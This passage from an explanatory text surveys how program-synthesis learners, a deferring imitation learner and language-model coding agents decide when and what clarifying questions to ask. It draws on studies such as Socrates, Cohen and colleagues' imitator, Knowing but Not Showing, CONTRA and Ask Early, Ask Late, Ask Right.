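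In a task about counting lines that contain text, marking parts took a median of 61 seconds per round, compared with 168 for writing an example. But people who marked parts needed about ten rounds instead of two, and the researchers found no significant difference in total time. On two of the three tasks, people who could only mark parts were the least likely of those who finished to end with a working program. On the third, they were slightly less likely to do so than the examples-only group. Examples, however, can't remove a step that makes no difference to the output, and several developers became frustrated when the same useless step kept coming back.

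The most recent of these systems, Socrates, describes behaviour in words and offers a choice. Barnaby and colleagues designed it for people like Alice, who wants every face but her own blurred. An older system might show her a crowded photograph and have her mark each face. Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo with three people in it. Alice is blonde, smiling and not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left, but not blonde. Person Y is blonde, but neither smiling nor on the far left. The software then asks who should stay unblurred:

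| Answer | Rule it leaves |
|---|---|
| Only Alice | Blur everyone who is not Alice |
| Alice and Person X | Blur everyone who is not smiling |
| Alice and Person Y | Blur everyone who is not blonde |
| None of the above | Blur everyone who is not on the far left |

To write such a question, Socrates works out when each pair of candidate programs would behave differently. It looks for a short description of a situation that separates as many pairs as possible, and groups the programs by what they would do there. It then merges the groups into at most four options of similar size, so that any answer eliminates a large share of the candidates. A penalty for long descriptions favors simple, readable questions but doesn't affect which rule wins.

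Barnaby and colleagues tested both styles of question on 18 computer science students. The students answered 88.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but gave the right output for only 64.1 per cent of the examples. The gap was wider with images, because people overlooked faces or misidentified objects. Both styles took about the same time to answer, except with tables, where typing out an example took 38 seconds longer.

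In the receipts example, at p = 0.7, an answer that is right 88.5 per cent of the time is worth about 0.55, and one that is right 64.1 per cent of the time is worth nothing.

In a separate test with simulated users who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. Two earlier systems found it in 76 to 78 per cent of the table and data-file tasks, and a third found it in 85.5 per cent of the image tasks. These systems failed mostly because they asked only about a fixed set of inputs and stopped once the remaining programs agreed on all of them, even though the programs could still disagree on other inputs.

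The perfect score also depends on the intended program being among the candidates, which the researchers ensured, and on the answers being right. Socrates discards every program that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended program. It needed four to six questions per task. If people's mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88.5 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of answering four questions in a row correctly. At 64.1 per cent accuracy, the chance is 17 per cent. A learner that lowered the probability of conflicting programs instead of discarding them could recover from a wrong answer, but it would need to ask more questions.

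### An imitator that hands over control

Another way to ask is to let the demonstrator take the next step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this whenever its leading explanations of the demonstrator disagree. It works as follows:

- The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and the imitator updates its belief in the models whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
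- It considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
- For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives, and acts on its own with that probability.
- These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

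Suppose one leading model gives a 90 per cent chance that the client would put a receipt in the 2026 folder and a 10 per cent chance of the 2025 folder, while another gives 20 and 80 per cent. The lowest figures for the two folders are 20 and 10 per cent, which add up to 30, so the imitator asks the other 70 per cent of the time. If the second model had given 95 and 5 per cent, the lowest figures would have been 90 and 5, and the imitator would have asked only 5 per cent of the time. It therefore asks because its models disagree, not merely because the client's own behaviour varies.

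Cohen and colleagues prove that the asking dies down. If w is the prior probability of the true model and A is the number of possible actions, then:

expected sum, over all steps, of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum covers an unlimited number of steps, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The true model also provably stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike earlier guarantees of this kind, this one doesn't assume that the learner can start afresh after a mistake.

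The bound is far too loose to predict how many questions a real system would ask. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/10,000, it is about 5 × 10^16. In a small simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models to choose from and asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,000 recommendations. Clients would have left if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in 20 runs.

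The guarantee requires the true model to be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this will often be unrealistic. Someone also has to choose α, which should be well below w, but w is unknown. If the prior comes from description length, w is very small for a demonstrator whose habits take many bits to describe. The imitator then needs a smaller α, so it considers more models and asks more often. The choice of rule language therefore affects how often the imitator asks, and Cohen and colleagues know of no clear standard for choosing one. The guarantee for rare events also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it.

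### Do language models ask?

A language model that receives a vague request must notice that the request has more than one reading, without a table of candidate rules to compare, and then ask about it instead of answering. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested these two abilities separately in ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

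When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so that figure overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity. When the models simply had to respond, they asked for clarification at most about 5 per cent of the time, and even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

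People may not be a good standard for how often a learner should ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a 2026 paper on choosing between objects that fit a description, cites earlier evidence that models ask less often than people do. But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations about a building task and found that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder, told to do "the same thing", went ahead without asking and then discovered that a lot of work had to be mirrored. A language model given a similarly unclear phrase, "the previous one", offered both readings and asked which was right.

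Programming requests leave more room for serious misunderstandings. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 419 tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Each task came with a list of the questions a programmer would need to ask, and an agent could ask up to five. When the researchers left GPT-5.5 to decide for itself, 59 per cent of its questions were on the list, but it asked only 15 per cent of the needed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32 per cent of them.

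An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks about any differences in what they do. With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of needed questions that were asked to 29 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the questions asked were needed. Programs can also differ because one has a bug, so a difference doesn't always mean the request is unclear.

CONTRA starts from the questions instead. It has the model propose many questions and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers and has the model write three programs for each. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different results. At least two programs in a group have to agree for a result to count, so a single bug is unlikely to create a difference. This is a practical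 way to test whether a question is distinguishing without a complete list of rules.

With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked 37 per cent of the questions on a reference list, and half of the questions it asked were on that list. It missed most of what a programmer would have wanted to know, and testing each question with six programs takes a lot of computing. The scores measure agreement with the list, not how much the final programs improved. The agents used little reasoning before answering, so they may do better with more.

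### Teaching models to ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that models rarely ask because training rewards responses that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer looks more helpful than a question. Its experiments did not test this explanation. If it is right, one remedy is to judge a response by how the conversation turns out. Fang and colleagues describe earlier work that simulates the next few turns and uses the outcome to decide whether asking or answering was better. They also describe a method that trains models to ask relevant questions that the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about software tasks.

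Developers can also separate deciding whether to ask from writing the question. The coding assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) has one trained model that judges whether a request is clear enough and another that writes the question if it isn't. Other agents need no extra training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent follows instructions to rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state. The agent must ask if the rating reaches a chosen threshold.

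A fixed threshold of this kind doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter. An assistant might be equally unsure which folder a receipt belongs in and which font to use for the label, but only the wrong folder could cause an error in a tax return. *When to Ask, When to Answer* comes closer to measuring how useful a question is. It compares common training methods by whether a model learns to ask only when the answer would narrow down which object the user might mean.

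Tests of these methods usually use another model to answer the questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates six types of user, so that the model under test doesn't always receive a neat reply. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming problems and makes them unclear by removing the goal, leaving out conditions or using vague words. In such a test, the simulated user can supply the missing information, but a real user may have left it out because they had never thought about it.

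### People who tire, slip or have not decided

Questions can become more annoying as they add up, and the answers less useful. Someone may answer the first two carefully and click through the next ten. The learner can respond by asking its most valuable questions first and stopping early, but then some needed questions may go unasked. Fang and colleagues found that, on average across four agents, the questions that passed all of CONTRA's checks included half of those needed, but the ones it asked within its limit of five included only 38 per cent.

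People also answer questions they haven't made up their minds about. Le and colleagues observed that users are often unsure what they want in rare cases they haven't yet seen in their data. A client who has never had a bill cross the new year may pick "2025" because it is the first option, and an assistant that treats the answer as certain will then apply it for years. Some of Le and colleagues' questions allow the answer "unknown". An assistant that gets that answer can put the receipt in the separate folder and ask again when the client has a reason to care.

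### Questions that never get asked, or come too late

A learner calculates the value of a question from its own probabilities, so it will place little value on asking when it is confident in the wrong rule. In the language with no word for "tax year", the assistant gave the calendar rule a probability of about 0.997, so it calculates that asking is worth only 0.16. If being asked is a loss of 1 to the client, the assistant will file without asking, and the client will lose 60 if they meant the tax year. A preference for short rules can therefore cause a mistake and also prevent the question that would have exposed it.

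An assistant that uses minimax regret is less exposed to this problem. Asking a reliable question leaves a regret of 1 under either rule, compared with 4 for the folder and 60 for filing by the wrong rule. The assistant therefore asks even if the tax rule seems very improbable, as long as it has thought of that rule. If neither rule is right, the answer to a well-chosen question may fit no candidate, which shows that something is missing. Offering an option such as "none of these" makes such an answer more likely.

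A learner can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied agents that carry out tasks of hundreds of steps and measured how much an answer helped at different points. Agents that learned the goal at the start had a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. After the first tenth of the task, learning the goal gave almost no benefit. Information about the inputs, such as which data to use, remained useful until about halfway. Agents that asked for any kind of information after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked.

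This makes it risky to start work and ask only when a difficulty appears. By then the agent may have built a lot on its first guess. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of clarification in coding involve a single function or a repair to an existing program. When an agent builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect the architecture and how its parts all connect.

Early questions are harder to choose because the learner has not yet met the cases where its rules give different answers. Cohen and colleagues' imitator deals with this by asking often at the start, when its models' predictions differ most. It can do so because the demonstrator is always available and nothing happens until the demonstrator has acted. But a robot that is already tipping a cup has no time to ask, and the client whose return is due tonight may be asleep.
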